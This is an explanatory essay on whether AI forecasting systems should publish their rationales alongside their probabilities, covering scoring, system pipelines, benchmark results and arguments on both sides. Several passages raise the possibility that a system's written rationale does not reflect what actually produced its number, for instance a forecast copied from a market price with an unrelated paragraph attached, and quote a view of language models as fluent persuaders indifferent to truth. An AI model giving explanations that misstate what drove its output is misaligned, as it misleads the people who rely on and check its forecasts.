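# Should AI Forecasting Systems Publish Their Reasoning Alongside Their Predictions?

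## What AI forecasting systems produce and what they could publish

An AI forecasting system is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, that a developer has equipped with search tools, prompts and a few statistical corrections so that it outputs probabilities for future events. Users ask such systems who will win an election, whether a central bank will cut rates, or how many cars a company will deliver next quarter. Statistical models have done some of this work for decades, but they need tables of past data. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a property whose neighbouring building has started to tilt. Anyone who reads the news report will mark the price down, but a model of past sales has no variable for that information. Weighing this sort of evidence is called judgmental forecasting, and the people who do it best are called superforecasters,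 a term from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting tournaments. Hiring a team of them takes weeks and a good deal of money, whereas an AI system produces a forecast in minutes for a few dollars.

Most systems generate a written explanation, called the rationale, along with the number. The company that runs the system can publish both, publish the number alone, or delay the rationale or limit it to certain readers. Forecasters disagree about which is best, and much of the disagreement is about what the rationale is and how the system produces the number.

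### A forecast about the common cold

In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander tried out a system from the company FutureSearch and described the result in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had recently started a project, Intercept, to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. Alexander asked how likely it was that the US rate of these infections would halve by 2040. Two minutes in, the system had launched three subagents (copies of the model with research tasks of their own) and retrieved 16 websites. After five minutes and $8 of credit it returned 7%, a list of 212 sources, and a rationale with four reasons:

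- More than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of vaccine work have failed. Even the COVID lockdowns reduced rhinovirus infections only modestly.
- Intercept's own roadmap puts a product at least five to seven years away. That leaves little time for trials, approval and mass use, on a budget under $500 million.
- Few people will keep up a regular nasal spray against a mild illness, and cleaning indoor air means expensive refitting of buildings.
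- The US does not routinely count colds across the population, so nobody might be able to verify a halving even if it happened.

The point about counting concerns whether the question could ever resolve as "yes", so the 7% partly reflects doubt about American record-keeping rather than about colds.

Alexander then ran the question through Preseen, a rival system, which gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster told him 5–10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the wording. The three forecasts are fairly close, but nobody will know before 2040 whether they are right.

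### Scoring a probability

Suppose 2040 arrives and infections have not halved. The usual grade for a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

If infections do not halve, FutureSearch's 7% would score (0.07 − 0)² = 0.0049 and Preseen's 8.8% would score 0.0077. Lower is better, so FutureSearch would be slightly ahead. If infections do halve, the scores would be 0.865 and 0.832, and Preseen would be ahead. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so that score is a useful baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing.

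The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If the true probability is *q* and the forecaster reports *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which rearranges to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term doesn't depend on *p*, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes 7% but says 0% to sound decisive expects a worse score, 0.0700 instead of 0.0651.

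Calibration is a narrower test than the Brier score. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 7% chance happen about 7% of the time, events given 70% happen about 70% of the time, and so on. Calibration is useful but not sufficient. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. The Brier score also rewards making that distinction.

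All of this works only over many questions. If 7% were exactly right for a whole class of questions like Alexander's, a forecaster who always said 7% would need roughly 3,000 independent questions to score two standard errors better than one who always said 8.8%. No plausible track record will show which company had the better forecast on colds.

### How the number comes about

Though details vary, most AI forecasting systems research a question, run several independent forecasts, combine them into one figure and then correct it. Alur and colleagues built such a system at the hedge fund Bridgewater and measured what each step contributes on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark for AI forecasters. This section follows their account because it is much more detailed than anything the commercial services publish.

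A forecast first needs a precisely worded question. "Will colds halve?" could refer to the total number of colds or to the number of people who catch one in a given year, and the two could have different answers. Resolution criteria prevent this ambiguity by fixing in advance what counts. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives a model question about a US law on self-driving vehicles. The question specifies which agency must gain authority and the date by which the president must sign the law, and it excludes executive orders, agency rulemaking and state law.

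The system next researches the question, because a language model contains nothing about events after its training data ends. In the better systems the search is agentic, meaning the model writes its own queries, then writes more based on the results. For prediction-market questions, FutureSearch runs six research agents in parallel, covering the current state of affairs, base rates (how often similar things have happened before), the key factors, the opinions of experts and markets, the strongest case for "yes" and the strongest case for "no". On the ForecastBench questions, Alur and colleagues got a Brier score of 0.1230 with no search and 0.1140 with their best agentic search.

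A single run may miss a crucial article, use the wrong base rate, or produce an odd forecast, so the Bridgewater system runs ten times independently on each question and averages the results. A single run picked at random scored 0.1182 on average, while the mean of ten scored 0.1140 (lower is better). Averaging always gives some improvement when runs differ, because squared error penalizes large misses disproportionately. If one run gives 0% and another gives 100%, their scores average 0.5 whatever the outcome, while the midpoint scores 0.25. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) likewise combines five runs per question. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) found that 86% of prize winners in one of its 2025 bot tournaments aggregated several forecasts.

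When Alur and colleagues had a model read all ten lines of reasoning and produce a forecast, the result was worse than the plain average (0.1168), apparently because the model gave too much weight to outliers. Giving a supervisor agent a narrower task worked better. The agent looks for points on which the runs disagree and searches for facts that would settle them. Its revised forecast replaces the average only when it is labelled "high" confidence. This brought the score to 0.1125.

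The last step is recalibration. Language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, so an event that deserves 85% may come out at 60%. Alur and colleagues suspect that this comes from training on human feedback. They correct it with Platt scaling, which here means converting the probability to log odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), multiplying by a constant (they use √3, about 1.73) and converting back. An average of 70% becomes 81%, and an average of 30% becomes 19%. If a system built this way published 7%, its figure before correction would have been about 18%.

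With this correction the score falls to 0.1076, compared with 0.1110 for the superforecasters' median forecast on the same questions. The correction moves the plain average of ten runs from slightly behind the superforecasters to slightly ahead of them, though that lead is within the noise. It involves no reasoning about any event. Alur and colleagues also stretched the superforecasters' forecasts, using the constant that gave them the best score, and the system still scored better.

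According to FutureSearch's *Forecast* documentation, after the research agents finish, a "world-modeling pass" adjusts each answer for consistency with thousands of earlier forecasts. The service also restricts yes-or-no forecasts to between 3% and 97%. Alexander got a 1% forecast from FutureSearch for a US–China treaty to slow down AI, so the 3% minimum must be newer than July or not apply everywhere. Where it applies, a published 3% can represent an estimate of one in thirty or one in a million.

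### How accurate the systems are

The Bridgewater figures come from questions whose answers were already known when the system ran. Its builders tried to keep later news from it, but estimate that about 1.65% of search results still contained some. Metaculus distrusts claims of parity that rest on such backtests, though it considers this one the most careful. Forecasts made before the event are better evidence, and they come from two main sources.

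One is ForecastBench's own live leaderboard. In July 2026 its organisers announced, in Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system came from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally good, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance 41% of the time (*p* = 0.41). For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was around 15%. Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters on questions drawn from prediction platforms, which make up half the benchmark and tend to involve one-off events. Software generates the other half from data series such as share prices, and answering those questions mostly involves looking up many numbers quickly.

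Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, objects that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, from which the institute extrapolates to the present. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the people in that round worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams, which do better. The company has an obvious commercial interest, but its objection to relying on the 2024 scores is sound. The institute lists this problem first among its own caveats and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

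Good Judgment also worries that AI systems copy prediction markets. Many systems are given the current market price, and an earlier model's forecasts on ForecastBench had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. A system that repeats the market price will look expert without adding anything. With market prices blocked, Bridgewater's system was still more accurate than the market on 76 ForecastBench questions (0.085 against 0.096, where lower is better). On a larger and harder set of 1,610 forecasts on heavily traded markets, it was less accurate than the market (0.1258 against 0.1106).

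The complaint about stale humans does not touch the other source, Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments, where paid professionals forecast afresh each season on some of the same questions as the bots. Metaculus uses a different score, on which zero means level and a negative number means that the bots did worse. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the series for a team of the ten best bots against a team of ten professionals:

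| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap has a *p*-value of 0.935, which is almost no evidence of a difference but doesn't prove a tie. In spring, when the gap was also small, the 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so a modest lead for either side would fit the data. The best individual people are still ahead, as four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer. The small gap applies only to the top bots, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

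The leading systems can fairly be described as about as good as the best humans on the questions these contests ask. Most of those questions resolve within months, and all of the spring tournament's resolved between January and May 2026. Nobody has a comparable record for forecasts of events as distant as 2040.

### What "publishing the reasoning" can mean

People who call for published reasoning may have quite different things in mind. From least to most, a company could release the following.

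| What the company releases | What a reader of the cold forecast gets |
|---|---|
| The number | 7% |
| The sources | Links to the 212 sources |
| A rationale | The four reasons, in a few paragraphs |
| The full reasoning trace | All the text generated along the way: search queries, notes, abandoned lines of argument, the estimate from each run |
| A model the reader can rerun | The prompts and code, or a calculation whose inputs the reader can change |

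A source list shows what the system retrieved but very little about what influenced the forecast. With 212 sources and four reasons, most of the sources probably had no effect on it. The rationale is meant to identify what did, but it is a single text, while the forecast may combine many runs and include a correction. The trace is closer to the raw process but far longer than most readers would tolerate.

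Rerunning a forecast can mean running the forecaster again with its code and prompts, or changing a disputed part of a worked model of the question to see how the answer changes. FutureSearch's cold forecast doesn't include such a model. Its rationale describes "a tough conjunctive chain of requirements", all of which must come true, but gives no probability for any of them. If the four requirements were independent and equally likely, each would need a chance of about 51% to produce 7% overall. But the rationale calls the biology "brutal", which suggests that this requirement is less likely than the others. If it had a 15% chance and the other three had about 78% each, the result would also be 7%. A reader who knows something about vaccines would want to know which set of probabilities is closer to what the forecast assumes. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting*, an essay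 presenting FutureSearch's approach, claims more generally that forecasters' reasons and models are often worth more than their final numbers.

Among commercial services, FutureSearch discloses a good deal. A forecast is private until the user chooses to publish it. According to FutureSearch's *Publish and Share a Forecast*, the public page includes the probability, the complete rationale and every source the agents read. It does not include the trace. FutureSearch's *Published forecasts* page says that "nothing is redacted" except the user's input data, but it also lists "trace mappings and analysis metadata" among the things the company removes. A public page may also note that the answer "was weighed against" some related forecasts, but visitors never see any of the user's own private forecasts that influenced the result.

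Other developers explain their method but not the reasons for particular forecasts. Cassi has described its pipeline in general terms. The maker of GreeneiBot2, which won the spring FutureEval tournament, has published an overview but no code. Preseen was still in closed beta in July, although it has public pages for some questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) links to several of them; de Neufville works with the company.

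Readers can rerun open-source forecasting systems. Metaculus publishes the code for its in-house bots and the full prompt. In the prompt, Metaculus instructs the model to write down the time remaining, the outcome if nothing changes, a scenario for "no" and a scenario for "yes" before giving a probability, so the structure of the resulting rationale is Metaculus's design. The best open-source entry in the spring, nostreambot, came 11th of 173. A second run of the same code will not reproduce the first exactly, because the model's output varies and the news changes.

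A company can decide when to release its reasoning separately from how much to release. It could publish at once, after some weeks, or once the question has resolved, which for Alexander's question would mean waiting about fourteen years. FutureSearch already does a version of late release. It has released public datasets of its agents' rationales for two sets of benchmark questions, together with the answers.

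Operators of forecasting systems can publish the reasons for a forecast to everyone, share them only with paying clients, or show them to an auditor who checks them in confidence. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots in its tournaments so that the bots cannot copy them. This precaution is sensible because other machines now read published forecasts. Crawlers that feed AI assistants can access FutureSearch's public pages, and the company also adds each forecast a user publishes there to the pool its system draws on when it adjusts its answers to other people's questions.

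## The case for publishing the reasoning

Much of the pressure to publish reasoning comes from forecasters who gave decision-makers good probabilities and found that nobody used them. One of them, a co-founder of FutureSearch, set out the company's position in the 2024 essay *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting*. In the comments, the co-founder describes senior people who glance at the calibration chart, nod, and then ask how they should use the forecast, even when it is highly relevant to their work.

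The essay divides a rationale into facts, reasons and models. The facts should link to primary sources. The reasons should ideally have held up in an argument between people who started on opposite sides. In 2019 Scott Alexander had pairs of opponents write joint summaries of controversial topics, and by the essay's count four of the eight pairs reached a shared conclusion. The models are calculations whose inputs a reader can change. Tournaments reward little of this work, because entrants face 30 to 50 questions and do best by getting each one roughly right and moving on. The co-founder once spent half a day on one Supreme Court case, modelling how ideology, the likely effects on society and lower-court rulings influence the justices, and the forecast kept improving. In a tournament that work would have earned a slightly better score on one question, but the models could also help with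 the next case.

The executive director of the Swift Centre, which runs forecasting workshops for British government departments, used to be a senior policy adviser at the UK Treasury. In *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers* (2026), the director writes that officials don't care whether one forecaster is 2% more accurate than another. It does help them to discover that two people in the same room, who thought they agreed because they used words like "likely", have forecasts 40% apart. A minister's private office will probably send back a raw percentage in a briefing as too technical, so the director wants to produce "a better-reasoned policy memo", even if the final advice looks the same.

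The two officials can see from the numbers that they disagree, but they can't do much about it until each explains where their number came from. Both organisations have a stake in this view, since one sells forecasts with rationales and the other runs workshops on reasoning. Advocates of publication make four arguments, which depend on different facts about readers and AI systems.

### Readers can find errors

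A reader who thinks 7% is too low for the cold forecast has no specific claim to correct if the company publishes only the number. The rationale contains claims readers can check, such as how far rhinovirus infections fell during the COVID lockdowns. A virologist who knows one is wrong can say so, and other readers can adjust for the error.

The essay's counterexample is a 2024 Good Judgment report in which 50 superforecasters assessed the origins of COVID-19. According to the report, they used base rates, scientific evidence, geopolitical context and the views of intelligence agencies, but it did not specify what these were. Ten of the 50 disagreed with the majority, and a reader could not find out why or decide which group was mistaken.

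A commenter on the essay who works in drug development suggests a way to check a rationale. Before the outcome is known, an assessor takes each claim the forecast depends on and asks whether the evidence established it, or only suggested it and the writer presented it as established. Doing this beforehand prevents anyone from later mistaking a lucky guess for sound reasoning. The check is more demanding than reading a rationale and finding it plausible, and experiments are needed to find out how often ordinary readers catch errors.

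### Nobody can score a long-range forecast in time

A sceptic can ignore the reasons for a forecast that resolves next month and wait for the outcome, but waiting isn't practical for a forecast about 2040. In *Improving judgments of existential risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue that tournaments are poorly suited to forecasting human extinction and similar disasters, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. They propose additional measures that don't require an outcome, including how well forecasters predict one another's judgments and how insightful their explanations are.

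Rare events make the problem worse. The FutureSearch essay points out that even after years of tournaments, superforecasters have had few chances to learn the difference between 0.1% and 1%. To show that 1% is too high for some class of events, a forecaster would need about 300 independent questions of that kind to all resolve "no". If the true probability were 1%, that would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and a shorter run of "no" would not be surprising. Forecasts of human extinction can't be tested this way, because there won't be 300 independent chances for it to happen.

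Published reasons also give readers something to check before the deadline. FutureSearch's rationale for the cold forecast puts a product at least five to seven years away. If Intercept has a working nasal spray in 2029, readers will know that one of the four reasons was wrong eleven years before they can score the 7% forecast.

Publishing reasons may not settle long-range disputes. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, had specialists and superforecasters discuss threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. Neither side moved the other much. The FutureSearch essay describes a similar exercise on AI, in which sceptical superforecasters moved from 0.1% to 0.12%. FutureSearch's co-founder attributes this to participants exchanging prose rather than models, and suspects they would have converged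 more by working from the existing quantitative models of AI progress. That might be right, but it is a guess, and the results so far count against the idea that exchanging reasons leads forecasters to agree.

### Decision-makers need to know which lever matters

Someone deciding what to do usually wants to change the outcome, and a single probability doesn't help much with that. Another commenter on the essay, who studies how experts make decisions, quotes a second-hand account of Dominic Cummings's experience in the British government during the pandemic. In that account, Cummings found that some of the most useful material explained what was going on rather than forecasting what would happen. These explanations helped officials think about their options and the likely consequences.

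The 7% forecast for colds could come from a probability of about 51% for each of the four requirements, or from 15% for the biology and 78% for each of the other three. If Intercept's funders could guarantee that people would use the spray, the forecast would rise to about 13% in the first case but only to 9% in the second, where they would do better to spend the money on virology. A national survey could also raise the forecast without preventing any infections, because one of the requirements is that somebody counts colds. A funder who saw only the overall forecast might mistake that increase for progress against colds.

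A company can provide some of this help without publishing its reasoning. FutureSearch forecasts the same outcome under each option a decision-maker is considering. One published example compares how much traffic into a city centre would fall if the city charged $9, $15 or a peak-hours fee. A city choosing among those three needs only the three numbers. The reasoning would help if the city thought of a fourth option, but it could also buy another forecast for a few dollars. This argument for publishing reasoning was stronger when each new forecast took a human team weeks.

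A commenter on the Swift Centre director's article, who spent over a decade as an analyst, says the best clients find published numbers not very useful. They want to question the forecaster about the assumptions and hear how changing them would change the answer. A written explanation allows only part of that, but a model the reader can rerun comes closer.

### Combining forecasts requires knowing what is behind them

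Suppose two systems each give 70% to the same event. The obvious combined forecast is 70%, but that may be far too low.

A FutureSearch employee raised this point in the discussion of the essay, using the example of a US president who receives several estimates of about 70% that a terrorist leader is at a certain location. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Assume that both forecasters started from 50%, which is odds of 1. A forecast of 70% is odds of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, so each forecaster's evidence multiplied the odds by 2.33. If the two bodies of evidence are independent, both multiplications apply:

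combined odds = 1 × 2.33 × 2.33 ≈ 5.44

That is a probability of about 84%. If both forecasters relied on the same intelligence report, its evidence counts only once and the answer remains 70%. ("Independent" here means that, once you know whether the leader is there, one forecaster's evidence tells you nothing more about the other's.)

The combined forecast also depends on where the forecasters started. If both started at 90% and each dropped to 70% after finding a different piece of bad news, the combined forecast should be about 38%. So two published forecasts of 70% could justify a combined forecast of 38%, 70% or 84%, depending on facts that appear only in the reasoning. A list of sources would help, but it would not show whether each system gave any weight to an article they both retrieved.

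A developer can avoid the problem by applying the same correction to every question, as Bridgewater's system does, regardless of how much the evidence behind its ten runs overlaps. In principle, someone with access to the reasoning could do better by making a larger correction when the runs found different evidence. Bridgewater's results are mixed. Access to the reasoning slightly helped its supervisor agent but didn't help the model that used the reasoning to write a new forecast.

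### Bright Line Watch tries it

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, published AI rationales alongside human forecasts in the summer of 2026. The group's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) compares three AI forecasters (Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch) with 568 political scientists and with the crowd on Metaculus. Most of the questions come from an index of possible threats to democracy, such as mass pardons of a president's allies or the suspension of habeas corpus. A companion page, *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), gives the rationales as each company supplied them. Readers can search the text, filter by period or status, and see which questions changed after the AI systems made their forecasts.

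In July the political scientists rated US democracy at 60 out of 100. The Metaculus forecasters expected that rating to fall to 51 by the end of the year, which would be the lowest in any of the group's surveys, while Mantic and FutureSearch both expected 56. Humans were more optimistic than the AI systems about whether at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede. The political scientists put the chance at 14%, after a correction for their past pessimism, and Metaculus put it at 17%. Preseen, FutureSearch and Mantic put it at 26%, 37% and 42%.

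Readers can look up the reasoning behind the higher AI forecasts, but not behind the human ones. Because of time constraints, Bright Line Watch did not ask the political scientists for their reasons. On Metaculus, the page for a related question, *Will three or more competitive Senate or governor races hold no general election debates*, listed the question with 93 forecasters and no comments.

The choice of base rate alone could account for a gap of this size. Bright Line Watch's *Concessions and non-concessions in the 2020 and 2022 elections for Congress* reports that 11% of losing major-party candidates explicitly refused to concede in 2020 and 4% in 2022. If the losing candidates in 20 competitive races decide independently, the chance of two or more refusals is about 19% at the 2022 rate and about 66% at the 2020 rate. A reader who knows which year's rate a forecaster used can judge whether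 2026 resembles that year. The definition of a concession also matters. *Dan Sullivan Concedes Alaska Senate Race While Citing Election Probes* (Hanson, 2026) reports that Sullivan waited until the day after certification, then accepted his loss while pointing to investigations that were still open.

The rationales were most useful when an AI system claimed that something had already happened. The table shows six questions about 2025–2026 on which humans and AI systems disagreed because of such a claim.

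| Question | Metaculus | Mantic | Preseen | FutureSearch | After people checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a senior military leader join a campaign or take a civilian executive post? | 7% | 24% | 100% | 99% | Resolved "yes" |
| Will a firm get a $100m federal benefit after $1m in spending linked to the president? | 13% | 31% | 97% | 92% | Resolved "yes" |
| Will a state lose its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics? | 3% | 5% | 98% | 61% | Not accepted |
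| Will the Justice Department announce a case against a top opposition figure? | 45% | 41% | 84% | 89% | Not accepted |
| Will the administration alter or delay a major economic statistic? | 25% | 14% | 38% | 85% | Not accepted |
| Will an official tell federal law enforcement not to enforce a court order? | 19% | 8% | 67% | 14% | Not accepted |

On the military question, Preseen and FutureSearch had found Nancy Lacore, a former head of the Navy Reserve who filed to run for Congress less than six months after leaving active duty. Her candidacy met the criteria, but the Metaculus crowd had missed it and Mantic's rationale did not discuss her. Preseen was almost equally confident about the law on lawsuits, at 98%, but Bright Line Watch did not consider its evidence sufficient to resolve that question. With only the numbers, the organisers would have had two forecasts near 100% and no way to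 tell which was based on a real finding and which on a misreading. In another case, the two systems cited past mergers, which led Metaculus to notice that a question misdescribed how the government reviews mergers, and to annul it.

This is good evidence that rationales help readers find errors, including errors in the questions, but weaker evidence that they help readers judge forecasts. Whether Lacore filed for Congress can be checked against public records, and the people who checked run the index. On the questions about 2027–2028, which cover events that can't have happened yet, the correlation between the Metaculus forecasts and the median AI forecast was 0.88, compared with 0.30 for 2025–2026. Most readers also have less patience than the people who run the index. Preseen's rationales average 1,513 words, so reading them for all 38 of the 2027–2028 questions would mean reading about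 57,000 words.

The rationales also exposed a mistake by FutureSearch, one of the AI systems. Bright Line Watch asked forecasters to assume that an event had occurred and then estimate what would follow, but FutureSearch plainly failed to make that assumption in one rationale. Some of the political scientists may have made the same mistake, but nobody can check because they gave only numbers.

### What the case takes for granted

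The argument from errors depends on readers being able to tell good reasons from bad ones, and not being persuaded by a rationale just because it is well written. The argument about long-range forecasts also requires that forecasts backed by good reasons tend to be more accurate. Otherwise, reading the reasons behind a forecast for 2040 doesn't help anyone judge whether it is likely to be right.

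Published reasoning helps people combine forecasts only if it gives the evidence that actually influenced each prediction. If a system reached 70% by copying a market price and then wrote a paragraph about troop movements, anyone who treats the paragraph as independent evidence will end up too confident. The other arguments for publishing depend less on this. A true explanation of how a virus spreads can help a minister even if it had no influence on the forecast. Similarly, Lacore's candidacy was a fact regardless of what produced the 99% forecast.

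Advocates also assume that forecasts stay about as accurate when their reasoning is published. This assumption would be wrong if people could use the reasoning to produce the signals a system looks for, or if they reacted to it in ways that changed the outcome.

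## The case for publishing only the number

In February 2024, Benjamin Tereick announced in *New Grantmaking Program* that the foundation Open Philanthropy would fund forecasting as a field in its own right. Tereick, who led that work, soon afterwards posted a sceptical comment under FutureSearch's essay. The comment listed uses for bare numbers that the essay had omitted, but it didn't dismiss rationales, and Tereick called the objections "weakly-held". FutureSearch's co-founder replied to the comment.

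### Tereick's objections and FutureSearch's answers

Tereick's first objection was that rationales take a lot of work to produce. It is also unclear what counts as a rationale, since on a broad reading of *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* the word could cover all of research. The co-founder's reply doesn't address the amount of work, but the essay partly does. It offers a choice between mediocre forecasts on more than 700 questions about AI safety and a good set of facts, reasons and models on a few of the easier ones, and the co-founder clearly prefers the latter. Both were writing when a rationale took a skilled person hours. FutureSearch's system now writes one as part of an $8 forecast, so most of the remaining work is the time readers spend reading and checking it.

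The second objection was that people sensibly rely on numbers with a good track record. Tereick's examples were weather forecasts and the election forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight. It would be nice to understand everything behind these forecasts, but they are useful even when we don't. The co-founder answered that election forecasts mostly satisfy curiosity. People prepare for every outcome whatever the odds, and a campaign choosing a running mate or deciding where to advertise needs a model of how voters behave.

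The reasoning behind a forecast can help an election campaign because the campaign is trying to change the result, but a grower can't affect a frost and can only decide whether to cover the trees. Suppose covering an orchard costs $1,000 and a frost would destroy $10,000 of fruit. The grower should cover the trees whenever the chance of frost is above 10% (1,000/10,000), and an explanation of where the cold air is coming from doesn't change that rule.

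Tereick also thought bare numbers were useful where no track record exists, because they show when opinion shifts. Many people had told Tereick that they didn't defer to Metaculus on when artificial general intelligence would arrive, but had learned something from how far its forecast had moved. The co-founder conceded that this was probably the best case for numbers alone. The case is somewhat weaker for AI systems, because readers can't tell from the number alone whether a rise from 7% to 12% reflects news or the company's switch to a newer language model.

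Numbers also show people where they disagree, and therefore where their reasons are worth discussing. In the Bright Line Watch survey, the gap between the Metaculus crowd's forecast and FutureSearch's was enough to show that the question about military leaders was worth checking, though finding Nancy Lacore's candidacy required the rationales.

Tereick's last objection was that some decision-makers ask for reasons because they don't believe the numbers, and a rationale written by an AI may only move them from "they're just making up numbers" to "it's all based on LLM hallucinations". The co-founder agreed that distrust explains some of the demand, but pointed out that Google DeepMind hired forecasters from the Swift Centre when it already had Metaculus forecasts on the same topics and a large internal prediction market. DeepMind presumably wanted something those numbers didn't provide. It's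 not obvious that this was reasoning, though, since the published result, according to the essay, listed a few points of disagreement and no complete argument.

When a human forecaster gives a candidate an 11% chance, listeners object that nobody could know it so precisely. Scott Alexander predicts in Astral Codex Ten that they will accept the same figure from an AI, because science fiction has taught them to expect such precision from machines. If he is right, companies need rationales less than Tereick's sceptics suggest, at least for winning people's trust. That leaves open whether people should trust the forecasts so easily.

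### Trading on a forecast

Some forecasting companies bet on their own forecasts. Preseen told Alexander that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, and FutureSearch said it was beating the stock market by 25%. *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* (Chernikova, 2026) reports that hedge funds are also testing models on Kalshi, although an economist thinks that parlays (bets that combine several outcomes) drive most of the growth.

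A company that trades has a reason to keep what it knows private. Suppose a contract costs 40 cents and pays $1 if an event happens, and the company's system estimates the chance at 55%. Each contract has an expected profit of 15 cents. Anyone else who learns what the company knows will also buy, and the price will rise towards 55 cents.

This is an argument for publishing nothing, since rivals can see from the number alone which way to bet, but the reasons are often worth more to them. If the question about military leaders had been a market priced at 7 cents, a bare forecast of 99% might not have moved the price far. Traders would have wondered whether the system had misread the question, as Preseen's 98% on the lawsuits question suggests it sometimes does. A link to Lacore's candidacy would have moved the price almost at once.

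A trading company's incentive also reverses once it has bought, because it can sell at a higher price if it convinces other people. Its motives for secrecy before buying and publicity afterwards have little to do with what helps readers.

There is also little sign that keeping general methods secret matters. FutureSearch has published its procedure for forecasting Kalshi markets, including its use of three separate models that each read the research and give a probability. According to Alexander, Preseen's AI has already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi, and people with similar systems are starting to compete for the rest. These competitors got started without reading Preseen's rationales for each bet.

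Forecasters can have motives other than money for withholding their reasoning. A commenter on the FutureSearch essay argued that the people best placed to predict artificial general intelligence are the least likely to explain their predictions, because some worry that a good explanation would help others build it sooner and the rest want to build it first. The co-founder thought this had become less true now that many people without a stake work on the subject, and suggested that philanthropists could pay experts to share their models.

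### Training on a rival's reasoning

Published reasoning can also help a competitor build a better system. A developer can train a model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation, and the full reasoning trace is especially useful for this because it includes the intermediate steps. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the raw trace from users and cited competitive advantage as one reason. Anthropic and Google showed users full traces for a time, then switched to summaries for their main models in 2025.

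For forecasting, this is a much stronger argument against publishing traces than against publishing rationales. The four reasons behind the cold forecast reveal almost nothing about which searches the system tried or how it weighed ten conflicting runs. Thousands of rationales paired with outcomes would be more useful to a rival, but FutureSearch has released datasets of that kind.

The lead that secrecy protects is also short. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems. A competitor could get most of the way to today's best forecasts without anyone's published reasoning, by waiting for the next general model.

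### Doing the work yourself

The economist and columnist Tim Harford doubts that a machine's finished product can help readers think better about a problem, as advocates of publishing the reasoning hope it will. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) compares it with asking a language model for an essay. However good the essay is, the person who asked for it has missed the thinking that goes into drafting and redrafting. Scenario planning, in which a group works through several possible futures, is likewise valuable partly because it gets experts and decision-makers into one room.

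Harford's main evidence is research by Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. An earlier column, *Why good forecasters become better people* (Harford, 2018), suggests an explanation. Someone who expects parliament to reject a Brexit deal must still ask what would lead it to accept the deal, and considering such alternatives reduces overconfidence. People may also find it easier to discuss a contentious subject as a question about the future than to argue about the present.

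The tournament research is about people who made forecasts, so it doesn't show whether readers of a rationale gain more than readers of a number. Someone who receives only "7%" may be driven to work out the reasons, or may copy the number into a briefing without thinking about them. Officials who want the benefits Harford describes could make their own forecast first and then compare their reasons with the system's, but only if the company publishes the system's reasons.

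Harford gives the number-only side more support when he points out that experts and language models are both good at plausible self-justification, and that a forecast tests it. In his early research, Tetlock collected predictions from experts with impressive explanations and found the predictions barely more accurate than chance. A fluent explanation can persuade readers without telling them anything about the forecast's quality, whereas an event's outcome can show that a probability was poor.

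### Predictions as bids for power

The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz raises a more basic objection in *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, where she describes many predictions as "power plays in disguise". She gives the example of an astrologer whom Louis XI of France planned to have thrown out of a window. When the king asked the astrologer to predict his own lifespan, he replied that he would die three days before the king, and Louis left him alone.

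In the podcast *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026), Véliz applies this to technology executives who announce that everyone will soon use AI for everything. The statement is meant to sell AI, though it sounds like a description of the future, and listeners who believe it buy AI. She also describes hiring software that rejects an unusual candidate. Other employers use software trained on much the same data, so they reject the candidate too, and the candidate's continued unemployment then seems to confirm the prediction.

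Part of Véliz's argument supports publishing only the number. She calls language models "the ultimate bullshitters", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speakers who aim to persuade without regard for the truth. If she is right, publishing a rationale makes the forecaster more influential without making the forecast any better.

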